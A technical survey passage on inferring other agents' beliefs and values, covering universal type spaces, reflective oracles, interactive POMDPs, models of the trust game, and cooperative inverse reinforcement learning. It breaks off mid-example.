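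This short list leaves out a great deal. It has no type that suspects the other agent of being deaf, for example. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in 1985, and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1993, constructed a universal type space that has room for all such suspicions. An agent's first layer is a distribution over $S$, the set of possible facts, which can include what each agent values. The second layer is a distribution over $S$ and the other agent's first layer, and so on. The layers must be coherent, so if the first gives the tiger an 85% chance of being on the left, the second must do the same. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of all hierarchies for the two agents in which nobody doubts anyone's coherence, then under mild mathematical conditions

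$$T_i \cong \Delta(S \times T_j)$$

where $\Delta$ means "all probability distributions over". Each hierarchy corresponds to exactly one belief about the facts and the other agent's hierarchy, so there is no further layer to add.

Nobody can compute with this space in general. Each point is an infinite list of distributions, each over a larger set than the last. There are uncountably many points but only countably many programs, so most points have no finite description. Rounding off a probability may do little harm, but dropping the higher layers can change the answer. In a 1989 example by Ariel Rubinstein, two players would take a profitable joint risk if a certain fact were common knowledge. They learn of it through automatic emails and confirmations, each with a small chance of getting lost. In equilibrium they still play safe, however many confirmations get through. An observer that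 ignored every layer beyond the hundredth could mistake a hundred confirmations for common knowledge and wrongly predict that the players will take the risk.

### Strategies with a grain of truth

Instead of modelling the other agent's beliefs, an observer can also keep a probability distribution over that agent's possible strategies (policies) and update it after each action. For this to work, the observer's prior must give positive probability to the other agent's actual strategy, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

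In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' strategies and maximises its expected reward. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually choose, Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions of play. Since every player then responds well to accurate predictions, play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

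A short calculation shows why even a small grain is enough. Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true strategy $\mu$. The observer's overall prediction $\xi$ is an average over strategies in which $\mu$ has weight $w$, so for every history $h$

$$\xi(h) \ge w\,\mu(h)$$

Suppose $w$ is one in a thousand and the true strategy is deterministic, so that $\mu(h) = 1$ for the history that occurs. Then the product of the probabilities that the observer gave to each of the other agent's actions never falls below 1/1000. Ten factors of one half or less would bring it to 1/1024 or lower, so even in an endless game the observer can give the other agent's next action a probability of one half or less at most nine times. If $w$ is zero, there is no such limit.

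Inference is difficult because the other agent is learning too. Its strategy is a best response to its own beliefs. The observer has to consider that strategy possible, and the other agent has to consider the observer's strategy possible. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about strategies in that class.

Some small classes of strategies contain their own best responses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in any single round by defecting. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies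 it faces, its best response is also in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains its own best responses. A player who may be facing tit for tat can have reason to try cooperating again after a round of mutual defection, and no strategy in the class does that.

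Adding the missing best response to the class does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) explains that the enlarged class changes the other player's beliefs, and so changes that player's best response, which may again be missing. Starting with a very large class does not help either, because there are too many strategies to give each one a positive probability. A prior can cover all computable strategies, but the best response to such a prior is generally not computable, so it lies outside the class.

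### Why mutual prediction can fail

Two groups of results suggested that no large class could work. Both apply to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable requirements on a class of strategies conflict. Suppose the matcher's strategy is deterministic. The mismatcher can then win every round by working out the matcher's next move and showing the other side. If the class contains the matcher's strategy and is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails, it also contains the mismatcher's strategy, so the matcher should be able to learn to predict it. But a matcher that predicted it and played a best response would start to win, and this one always loses. The matcher therefore either cannot learn to predict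 every strategy in the class or is not playing a best response. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the result also covers randomised strategies, provided that the class has a deterministic counterpart for each of them.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) bears more directly on inferring values, because its players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose the matcher gets 1 for a match and a private bonus of 0.01 for showing heads. She is indifferent only if she thinks the mismatcher will show heads with probability exactly 0.495. With any other belief, she has a definite best choice. If her bonus could have been any number in some range, the chance that her belief makes her exactly indifferent is zero. Rational players therefore almost never randomise. But if one player correctly predicts the other's definite choice, the first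 will exploit the prediction, and the other will notice and change its behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

Foster and Young conclude that in some situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other from their actions alone. *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning* calls this an uncertainty principle. If the agents are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs at the start, even infinite repetition does not solve the problem. But the argument depends on exact maximisation. Boltzmann-rational players always randomise, and their probabilities change gradually with their beliefs, so a correct prediction need not make itself false.

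### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues made mutual prediction consistent by allowing random answers at the points where any definite answer would be wrong. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The best-known kind determines whether an ordinary program will ever finish, but it cannot in general predict programs that use the oracle themselves. Given a program $M$ and a number $p$, a reflective oracle reports whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if $M$ consults the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

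The hardest test is a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, making the answer false. Always answering no would also be false, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

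An agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities $u_0$ and $u_1$ between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability $(u_1 - u_0 + 1)/2$ and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. If $u_1 = 0.7$ and $u_0 = 0.4$, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, in which case the agent acts at random. In matching pennies, the only consistent outcome is that both players show heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it.

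Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class consists of every strategy that a randomized program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can carry out. If a program may never finish, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one of the possible outputs. The class includes all computable strategies. Such a program can also compute an average over the class and a best response to that average, so a Bayesian agent with a prior over the class is itself a member.

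No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on it. Their procedure takes the first $k$ questions, tries answers in steps of $2^{-k}$, runs the programs for $k$ steps to look for contradictions, and backtracks if it finds one. Each answer eventually converges, but there is no way to tell when it is close.

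The solution is consistent with the impossibility results because each assumes something that is false of this class. Nachbar's result assumes that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart, but some strategies in this class have none. For example, one strategy queries the oracle in round $t$ for the $t$-th program's action and does the opposite, so every deterministic program in the class differs from it in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument assumes that payoffs could be any real number in some range. This class is countable, so it cannot include all such payoffs, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. An observer that thinks another agent's payoffs could be any real number is still in the situation Foster and Young describe.

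Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to games with any number of actions. They also proved convergence in known repeated games, which Leike and colleagues had said followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem but had not fully proved.

If the players do not know the game, Bayesian agents can fail to reach an equilibrium even with a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the mismatcher wins only a third of the time. It could win every round by reversing the matcher's pattern. But each player's prior leaves it almost certain that departing from its routine would mean no reward ever again, so neither tries anything else or discovers the mistake. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random from its current belief, acts as if it were true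 for a while, and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough that, even in an unknown game, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1.

Meulemans and colleagues extended the approach to agents that regard themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma may both cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. As an alternative to a reflective oracle, Meulemans and colleagues propose a reflective universal inductor, an average over all programs that can query an oracle about that same average. It leaves out the probability that a program never finishes instead of assigning it arbitrarily. However, every agent must have the same prior, and a limit on the number of queries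 per step means agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

All these constructions require the agents to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of the same culture. Since different oracles can produce different equilibria, sharing one comes close to agreeing in advance on how to play. A human and a robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can reasonably make such an agreement because they want the same thing, but agents with conflicting aims may have no reason to.

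### Predicting behaviour without learning values

Even where these results apply, they concern what the other agent will do, not what it wants. In the setting of Wyeth and colleagues, players do not know each other's payoffs and would have no use for them, because they do not assume that the others act optimally. Even perfect prediction therefore does not reduce the ambiguity between reward functions.

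Equilibrium play can make the problem worse. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies values a match on heads at 3 and a match on tails at 1, while the mismatcher values every win at 1. In equilibrium, the matcher still shows heads half the time, because the mismatcher could exploit any other frequency. The mismatcher changes instead, showing heads only a quarter of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good for the matcher. An observer that watched only the matcher would see no sign that she cares more about heads, because the evidence is in her opponent's behaviour.

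False beliefs can mislead the observer here too. The mismatcher who always shows heads is easy to predict, but an observer that assumed this player understood the game would conclude that it probably wanted the coins to match, because they match two-thirds of the time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any set of deterministic strategies, the agents can hold beliefs that make each strategy a best response and are never contradicted by what the agents see. To infer values, the observer therefore still has to restrict what the other agent might believe.

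## Computing nested beliefs and fitting them to observed play

Limiting the number of levels makes a nested model finite, but the number of models to solve still grows exponentially with the number of levels. It also grows with the length of the history, because agent $i$ doesn't see what $j$ observes. At every step, each model of $j$ splits into one version for each observation $j$ may have made. In the two-agent tiger game, $j$ can hear a growl from the left or right, along with a creak from the left door, a creak from the right door, or silence. These six possible observations can turn one starting model of $j$ into 36 versions after two steps and 216 after three.

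In Hoang and Low's *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (2013), a leading I-POMDP planner had to consider 66,110 interactive states to plan two steps ahead in a game with only ten physical states. Planning three steps ahead required 1,587,010, and the planner ran out of memory. Practical methods therefore approximate the nested belief, simplify the model of the other agent, or learn which hypotheses are worth checking.

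### The interactive particle filter

A particle filter represents a probability distribution as a collection of guesses, called particles. In the one-agent tiger game, an agent might start with 500 particles that place the tiger on the left and 500 that place it on the right. After a growl on the left, it gives each left particle a weight of 0.85 and each right particle a weight of 0.15. It then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to these weights, and about 850 of them will place the tiger on the left.

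Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extended this to I-POMDPs. In their interactive particle filter, each particle holds a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose belief may itself be a set of particles. After $i$ acts and observes something, the filter does the following:

1. For each particle, it solves $j$'s decision problem according to the model in that particle, and picks one of $j$'s best actions.
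2. It draws the next physical state, given what both agents did.
3. It makes a copy of the particle for each observation $j$ could have received, and updates $j$'s belief in each copy. If $j$'s belief is only about the physical state, this is an ordinary POMDP update. Otherwise the filter runs itself again on $j$'s particles.
4. It weights each copy by the probability of $j$'s observation multiplied by the probability of what $i$ observed.
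5. It draws a new set of the original size from the weighted copies, so the set doesn't keep growing.

Suppose there are only two particles, one for each position of the tiger, and $j$ starts with a belief of 0.5 in both. Both agents listen, $i$ hears a growl on the left and no creak, and each particle splits in two.

| Tiger | $j$'s new belief that it is on the left | Probability of $j$'s growl | Probability of what $i$ heard | Weight | Share of total |
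|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.650 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.765 | 0.115 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.135 | 0.115 | 0.13 |

These shares match the earlier exact update for the same game. The error comes from the last step. If the filter draws two particles independently from these four, it will pick the first one both times slightly more than half the time, and $i$ will then be certain that the tiger is on the left. With more particles, the result approaches the exact belief.

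With 1,000 particles, the filter took 0.33 seconds to do a level-1 update in the tiger game on a computer of the time, while a method that evaluated a regular grid of beliefs took 85 seconds. At level 2, the filter took about 12 minutes and the grid method about 77 minutes. The filter also needed many more particles at level 2 to reach similar accuracy, and it uses a full set at every level, so the total grows exponentially with depth. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz derived an error bound for level 1 but found it hard to get a useful one for deeper levels. A slight error in the belief that $i$ attributes to $j$ can change which action looks best for $j$, and therefore change the whole prediction.

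Sampling is risky for an observer trying to learn values because this filter updates $j$'s belief at each step but never changes $j$'s frame, which includes the reward function. If the true reward function has a probability of 0.1 and the filter draws ten particles, there is a 35% chance that none of them contains it, and the filter cannot add it later, whatever the evidence.

### Assuming that the other agent can see everything

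Hoang and Low's method, I-POMDP Lite, avoids beliefs about beliefs by assuming that the other agent sees the true state of the world and thinks everyone else does too. The other agent's behaviour then depends only on the state, so a planner can compute it once and look it up when needed.

The planner finds this behaviour by solving nested MDPs. A level-0 agent treats the other's actions as random and plans accordingly. A level-$k$ agent expects the other to reason at some lower level, with equal probability for each unless it knows better. Because every solution is reusable, a level-3 agent needs to solve only six MDPs, compared with about a thousand POMDPs in the earlier example with ten candidate models at each level. The planner itself still has imperfect senses, so it keeps an ordinary belief about the physical state:

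$$b'(s') \propto O_i(s',a_i,o_i)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,P(a_j \mid s)\,b(s)$$

Here $P(a_j \mid s)$ comes from the stored solutions. In this update, $i$ sees $j$'s action and learns about the state from it, because $j$ is assumed to know the state.

Hoang and Low tested both kinds of planner in 1,000 contests of 40 rounds in a zero-sum game. Against an opponent with imperfect senses, as the I-POMDP planner assumed, that planner averaged 13.3 after 177 seconds of planning, while I-POMDP Lite scored 17.4 after less than half a second. Against an opponent that could see everything, the I-POMDP planner scored −37.9 and I-POMDP Lite scored 24.2. The first comparison mostly reflects how far each planner could look ahead, since the I-POMDP planner managed only two steps. The second shows how much underestimating an opponent's knowledge can lower a planner's score.

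These contests tested prediction when the opponent's reward function was already known. The assumption is riskier when the reward function has to be inferred. As with the swapped snacks, an observer that assumes people know about something they missed can draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

### Learning which hypotheses to check

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) keeps the nested beliefs but checks fewer of them. "Amortized" means that most of the computation happens in advance. Neural networks trained on simulated interactions propose likely goals. For each proposed goal, the program still plans and updates beliefs explicitly to test how well it explains the behaviour.

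The program also has to correct for how often the networks propose each goal. It does this by dividing each proposal's weight by the probability of proposing that goal. Suppose two goals explain the behaviour equally well, but a network proposes the first 60% of the time and the second 10%. In 100 proposals, the first goal appears about 60 times with weight 1/0.6 and the second about 10 times with weight 1/0.1, so each has a total weight of about 100. A goal that the network never proposes gets no weight, however well it fits the behaviour.

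In one test, a simulated agent called Alice wants to put two particular blocks out of ten next to each other, and another called Bob wants to help or hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. An observer has to work out which Bob is trying to do. With 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible goals for Bob, there are 90 hypotheses. Jha and colleagues' method checked only six and was about as accurate as checking all 90. The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, but that was enough to narrow the search.

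In the other test, drivers at a junction could not see every car and sometimes honked to warn a driver who seemed unaware of them. Here, nine hypotheses did about as well as 72. A neural network trained to predict actions directly, without modelling anyone's beliefs, did much worse and never correctly predicted a honk. Jha and colleagues report the saving in hypotheses checked but not in running time, and they tested only up to level 2. The simulated agents also used the same kind of nested reasoning as the method, which gave it an advantage it might not have with people.

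### Inferring several agents' rewards at once

An observer cannot always infer agents' reward functions one at a time. Bob, for example, acts on what he thinks Alice wants, but whether he is helping her depends on what she actually wants.

Suppose Alice wants to leave a room by the left door but starts towards the right one by mistake. Bob sees this and closes the left door. Both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, and Bob gets a reward of 1 for closing the door that suits his purpose. An observer who knows what Alice wants, and assumes that Bob does too, will be 88% sure that he is hindering her. But Alice's first step made Bob 88% sure that she wanted the right door. With that belief, a helper would close the left door with probability 0.82 and a hinderer with probability 0.18. An observer who works through Bob's inference will therefore be 82% sure that he is trying to help.

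Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, study teams whose members may start without knowing each other's goals. Their method first uses each member's behaviour so far to estimate the probability of each of several predefined reward profiles. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL for one member at a time, simulating the teammates according to those changing probabilities. In a simulated two-player search-and-rescue task, it recovered the rewards of agents who knew their teammate's goals and of agents who had to infer them. The results depended heavily on which profiles the researchers supplied.

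### The ten-round trust game

Most of the evidence from real people comes from a game between an investor and a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it, $a_I$, to the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee sends back any part of it, $a_T$. The investor ends the round with $20 - a_I + a_T$ and the trustee with $3a_I - a_T$. If both cared only about money and reasoned perfectly, the trustee would return nothing in the last round, so the investor would send nothing. The same logic would then apply to each earlier round, back to the first. Real players usually send and return substantial amounts.

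Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, modelled the game as an I-POMDP. A single number $\alpha$, called guilt, stands for a player's values. If $\chi$ is the player's own payoff in a round and $\chi'$ is the partner's, the round is worth

$$r = \chi - \alpha\max(\chi - \chi',\, 0)$$

to that player. Guilt can be 0, 0.4 or 1. Suppose the investor sends all 20 units, so the trustee holds 60.

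| Trustee returns | Trustee keeps | Worth to trustee, $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each player knows their own guilt $\alpha$ and infers the partner's from the history of play. Hula and colleagues assumed Boltzmann-rational choice with $\beta = 1/3$. A trustee who thinks only about the present round would return 30 with probability 0.93 if $\alpha = 1$, 0.07 if $\alpha = 0.4$, and almost never if $\alpha = 0$. By Bayes' rule, an investor who initially considered the three values equally likely and saw a return of 30 would be 93% sure that $\alpha = 1$.

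The players in the model learn much more slowly than that. Each starts with a count of 1 for every value of guilt, adds to each count the probability of the observed action under that value, and divides by the total. After one return of 30, the belief that $\alpha = 1$ is only 0.48, and after three it is 0.63, whereas Bayes' rule would put it above 0.999. This approximation, which came from earlier work on the game, is closer to learning how often a partner behaves in each way than to learning one fixed trait. As with growls in the tiger game, only the totals matter, not the order of the rounds.

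The model also includes depth of reasoning and a planning horizon. At level 0, a player learns about the partner's guilt but assumes that the partner isn't learning. (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi would call this level 1.) A level-0 trustee sees no way to influence the investor and so has no reason to plan ahead. Level-0 and level-1 investors therefore predict the same behaviour from the trustee, so raising the level makes a difference only at even levels for investors and odd levels for trustees. The planning horizon is 0, 2 or 7 further rounds. A trustee who looks far ahead may return extra money early on to encourage larger investments later.

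Even with five options for each player, there are 21 possible outcomes per round and about 17 trillion possible games. Hula and colleagues' program simulated only thousands of possible continuations from the current round, and spent more of them on promising actions. It planned two rounds ahead 200 times faster than an earlier method, which made longer horizons practical.

### What the fits found

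Hula and colleagues simulated 2,025 games to test whether ten rounds were enough to infer a player's settings. They recovered guilt very reliably but tended to overestimate trustees' depth of reasoning. The largest errors were for investors who planned seven rounds ahead. If the trustee planned only two rounds ahead, the researchers often inferred that the investor did too, because looking further ahead gained the investor nothing against that trustee.

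They then fitted the model to the play of nearly 200 pairs of real people. The investors were all healthy volunteers. Some trustees had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable relationships, and the others were healthy people in three comparison groups. Trustees with the disorder had lower fitted guilt than anonymous healthy trustees. Investors who faced trustees with the disorder, or healthy trustees of similar social and economic status, also appeared to plan less far ahead than those who faced anonymous trustees. This second result may be wrong, because in the simulations a partner's erratic play could make a far-sighted investor look short-sighted.

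*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) examined where this model failed, using data from 93 pairs, 55 of which had a trustee with borderline personality disorder. The model overestimated investments in those pairs by about 30% and missed sudden breakdowns. In one game, the trustee returned little in round 3 and the investor sent nothing in round 4. In 200 simulations of that round with the best-fitting settings, the investment dropped to zero only 11% of the time.

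The extended model adds two features. *Social risk aversion* multiplies the value of the money the investor keeps, so some investors send less regardless of how the trustee behaves. *Irritation* rises when a partner does worse than expected and falls when they do better. An irritated player is more likely to act with no guilt, no planning and no regard for what they have learned about the partner. Players can also form beliefs about how irritable their partner is. With both features, the simulated investment in round 4 dropped to zero in 43% of runs.

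The original I-POMDP did not allow one agent's actions to change another's reward function directly. Adding irritation to the model removes that restriction. If a bad return can temporarily set someone's guilt to 0, an observer cannot describe their values with one fixed $\alpha$ and must also track their mood, which depends on the history.

The next table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each version assigned to people's choices, calculated from the reported fits. Guessing among five options would give 20%.

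| Version of the model | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, depth and planning | 27% | 32% |
| With social risk aversion | 38% | 39% |
| With irritation as well | 43% | 47% |

In the full model, trustees with the disorder again had lower fitted guilt, averaging 0.32 compared with 0.49, but the difference in investors' planning was no longer significant. Hula and colleagues found that 60% of these trustees, and 29% of the healthy ones, either had no guilt or were unaware that a partner could become irritated. They defined this category after looking at the same data, so it needs to be tested on new players.

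Later studies had people play as investors against a computer algorithm that imitated earlier trustees. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (Luo, Hétu and colleagues, 2018) tested 78 people from a trial that had randomly assigned babies from poor families to five years of intensive early education or to a control group, along with 252 other adults. Average investments did not differ significantly between the groups. In the fitted model, people who had received the early education planned further ahead than the 252 other adults, but not significantly further than the trial's control group. Their average depth of reasoning was lower than that control group's (2.05 compared with 2.83), though the difference was only just significant ($p = 0.047$).

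Reiter, Hula and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, followed 570 people aged 14 to 25 for about a year and a half. Investments rose with age, and also within the same person over time. Of the model's seven parameters, only social risk aversion changed along with investments. Older participants showed no sign of feeling more guilt or reasoning more deeply about their partners.

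### Simpler explanations of the same choices

A good fit shows that a model of nested beliefs can reproduce people's choices, but a simpler process might produce the same ones, as some evidence from these studies suggests. In an earlier version of the trust-game model, level-0 investors never updated their beliefs about the trustee. Hula and colleagues found in 2015 that this version fitted far better than the same model with learning added, which did worse than random guessing. Their own model, in which these investors do learn, gave investors' choices a typical probability of 31%, compared with 30% for the version without learning. It also assumed noisier choices, so even this small gain may not come from the learning.

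In the 2018 study, the largest improvement in fit for investors came from adding social risk aversion, which requires no reasoning about the partner. Irritation is also partly a simple reaction of retaliating after a poor return and relenting after a good one. The study compared only extensions of the same I-POMDP. A stronger test would include a rule with no model of the partner, such as repeating the last investment unless the return was disappointing, in which case the investor cuts it.

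The 2018 model also uses seven parameters to explain ten choices per person. Hula and colleagues tested whether the extra parameters were justified using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises each parameter and for which lower is better. They applied a small-sample correction that reduces the penalty per parameter from about 2.3 to 0.5, and the full model then has the best score for both roles. With the usual penalty, the three versions in the table would score about 32.8, 30.9 and 32.9 for investors and 29.7, 30.5 and 31.3 for trustees. Irritation would then not improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters for either role. Their likelihood-ratio tests did favour the full model, so the case for it depends on how heavily one penalises complexity.

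Alternatively, people may recognise many kinds of partner without representing anyone's beliefs about anyone else. Hula and colleagues accept that a long enough list of partner types could in principle replace the levels of reasoning. They prefer the levels because these are easier to interpret psychologically, and because an earlier brain-imaging study found different signals associated with level-0 and level-2 thinking. The imaging result is some evidence for the distinction, but the signals could also reflect something else that varies with the fitted level, such as how closely people attend to the game.

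The doubt about nested beliefs affects estimates of guilt less than estimates of depth of reasoning, because researchers can also estimate guilt in games that need no nested model. Luo and colleagues' participants played a second game in which they accepted or rejected a stranger's proposed split of \$20, and rejecting it left both with nothing. They were told that every offer came from a different person, so they had little reason to consider what a proposer thought of them. Among participants who received many generous offers, those who had received the early education rejected 43% of the splits that favoured them, compared with 4.5% in the trial's control group. The groups had only 25 and 15 people, but the difference was visible in the choices themselves.

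An experiment could test whether people compute nested beliefs by changing only what one player thinks the other knows, while keeping the payoffs and history of play the same. For example, experimenters could tell half the investors that the trustee cannot see how much they sent in earlier rounds. This should change how investors play if they think about what the trustee has inferred, but not if they react only to past returns.

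## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The investor and trustee in the trust game have partly opposed interests, so each has to consider that the other's generosity may be a tactic. A robot built to help someone can face a simpler problem, because neither side gains by misleading the other. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, models this case. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward parameter $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither teaching nor learning is explicitly rewarded.

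### Earlier models of helping and teaching

Fern and colleagues' assistant for users with a hidden goal is a special case of CIRL in which $\theta$ is the goal. Their model treats the user as part of the environment. The assistant learns from the user's actions, but the model does not include users who change their actions to teach the assistant.

*Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) models the teacher as an agent with beliefs about the task and about the robot. The robot's hidden state contains this model and whatever the robot has to learn, such as the right angle for a screwdriver. Words, gestures, demonstrations and praise all count as observations. Woodward and Wood expected this setup to produce useful conversation without special programming. For example, a robot might interrupt to tell the teacher that it understands one step and is less sure of another,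 because correcting the teacher's belief about what it knows would lead to better lessons.

Woodward and Wood's proposal is as hard to compute as any other I-POMDP, and they left open how many levels to use, which model to put at the bottom, and what the robot's reward should be. In their first experiments, they rewarded the robot for being certain about what it was learning. CIRL instead rewards the robot for how well things go for the human, so it has a reason to learn only what helps the human.

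### The rules of the game

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set $S$ of world states, a set of actions for each player, and the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that the human's action $a^H$ and the robot's action $a^R$ move the world from $s$ to $s'$;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which gives both players the same reward;
- a probability distribution $P_0$ over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know;
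- a discount factor $\gamma$.

At the start, a state and a value of $\theta$ are drawn from $P_0$, and the human observes $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. Both receive the reward, but the robot does not see it, since it could reveal $\theta$.

Each player's policy may depend on the whole history, and the human's may also depend on $\theta$. Because the players share a reward, the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. They could achieve this expected reward if they agreed on a plan before the human learned $\theta$.

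### Turning two players into one

Finding the best joint plan for a team is normally much harder than solving a POMDP. The general problem, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and known algorithms can take doubly exponential time. Much of the difficulty arises because each player has seen things the others have not, so a joint plan has to cover every combination of private histories.

In a CIRL game, the only private information is $\theta$, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule $\delta$, which assigns an action to each possible value of $\theta$. The human applies the rule to the true value. If the resulting action is $a^H$, the coordinator can rule out every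 value for which the rule prescribed something else:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the same update as for a user with a hidden goal, except that the probability of an action given $\theta$ now comes from the agreed plan and not from a guess about human nature.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is a pair $(s, \theta)$, so it has $|S| \times |\Theta|$ states. With 100 world states and 11 possible values of $\theta$, the POMDP has 1,100 states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of policies in the game, some policy for the coordinator earns the same total reward. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, except that the human's policy also uses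 $\theta$ itself. The robot can then forget the history, just as the agent in the tiger game can forget the order of the growls.

The reduction makes the hidden state small, but the coordinator can still have many rules to choose from. If the human has three actions and $\theta$ has 11 possible values, there are $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ rules at each step. Faster solvers exploit how a person picks actions.

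### Why the players need no models of models

In the two-agent tiger game, each layer of belief differs from the one below, because each agent hears growls that the other does not. In a CIRL game, the robot's belief about $\theta$ depends only on the prior, the agreed plan and the history, all of which the human knows. She can therefore compute the robot's belief exactly, and the robot knows that she can. All further layers repeat the same distribution, so neither player has to represent them separately.

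| | I-POMDP | CIRL game |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Each agent may have its own | Both receive the human's |
| Starting beliefs | Agents may disagree | Both know the same prior |
| Observations | Private and possibly misleading | Both see the state and all actions |
| What is hidden | The state and the other agent's beliefs, rewards and abilities | Only $\theta$, and only from the robot |
| Solution | One agent's best response to its models of the other | A pair of policies chosen together |
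| End of the recursion | A level-0 model that the modeller supplies | The robot's belief, which both can compute |

Dropping any of these assumptions can bring the difficulty back. If the human thinks the robot started out undecided when it was 90% sure she wanted staples, she will misjudge how much teaching it needs. If the robot has seen something she has not, she has to guess what it believes, as in partially observable assistance games. And if the two want different things, she may have a reason to mislead the robot, which then has to consider why she acted as she did.

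CIRL also does not avoid the problem of choosing among equilibria. Its players predict each other's behaviour correctly only because the model assumes that they have agreed on a plan, whereas an I-POMDP agent makes a definite prediction that may be wrong.

### Ordinary IRL as half of a solution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a two-phase version of the game to study how people teach robots by demonstration. The human acts while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. The robot learns nothing more in the second phase, so it does best by maximising reward for the mean of its belief about $\theta$. This result extends Ramachandran and Amir's result for an observer that must commit to a policy.

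How the robot should form that belief depends on how the human demonstrates. Suppose she does what would be best if the robot did not exist, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call *demonstration by expert*. The robot's best response is then to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to work out which values of $\theta$ would make her actions optimal, and to act on the result. If she instead makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann formula, the robot's best response is Bayesian IRL. But a human who knows that the robot is learning by IRL can often do better by acting differently than she would alone.

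The office-supplies example shows the gain. The human values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, and the robot has a uniform prior over $\theta$ from 0 to 1. The human can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

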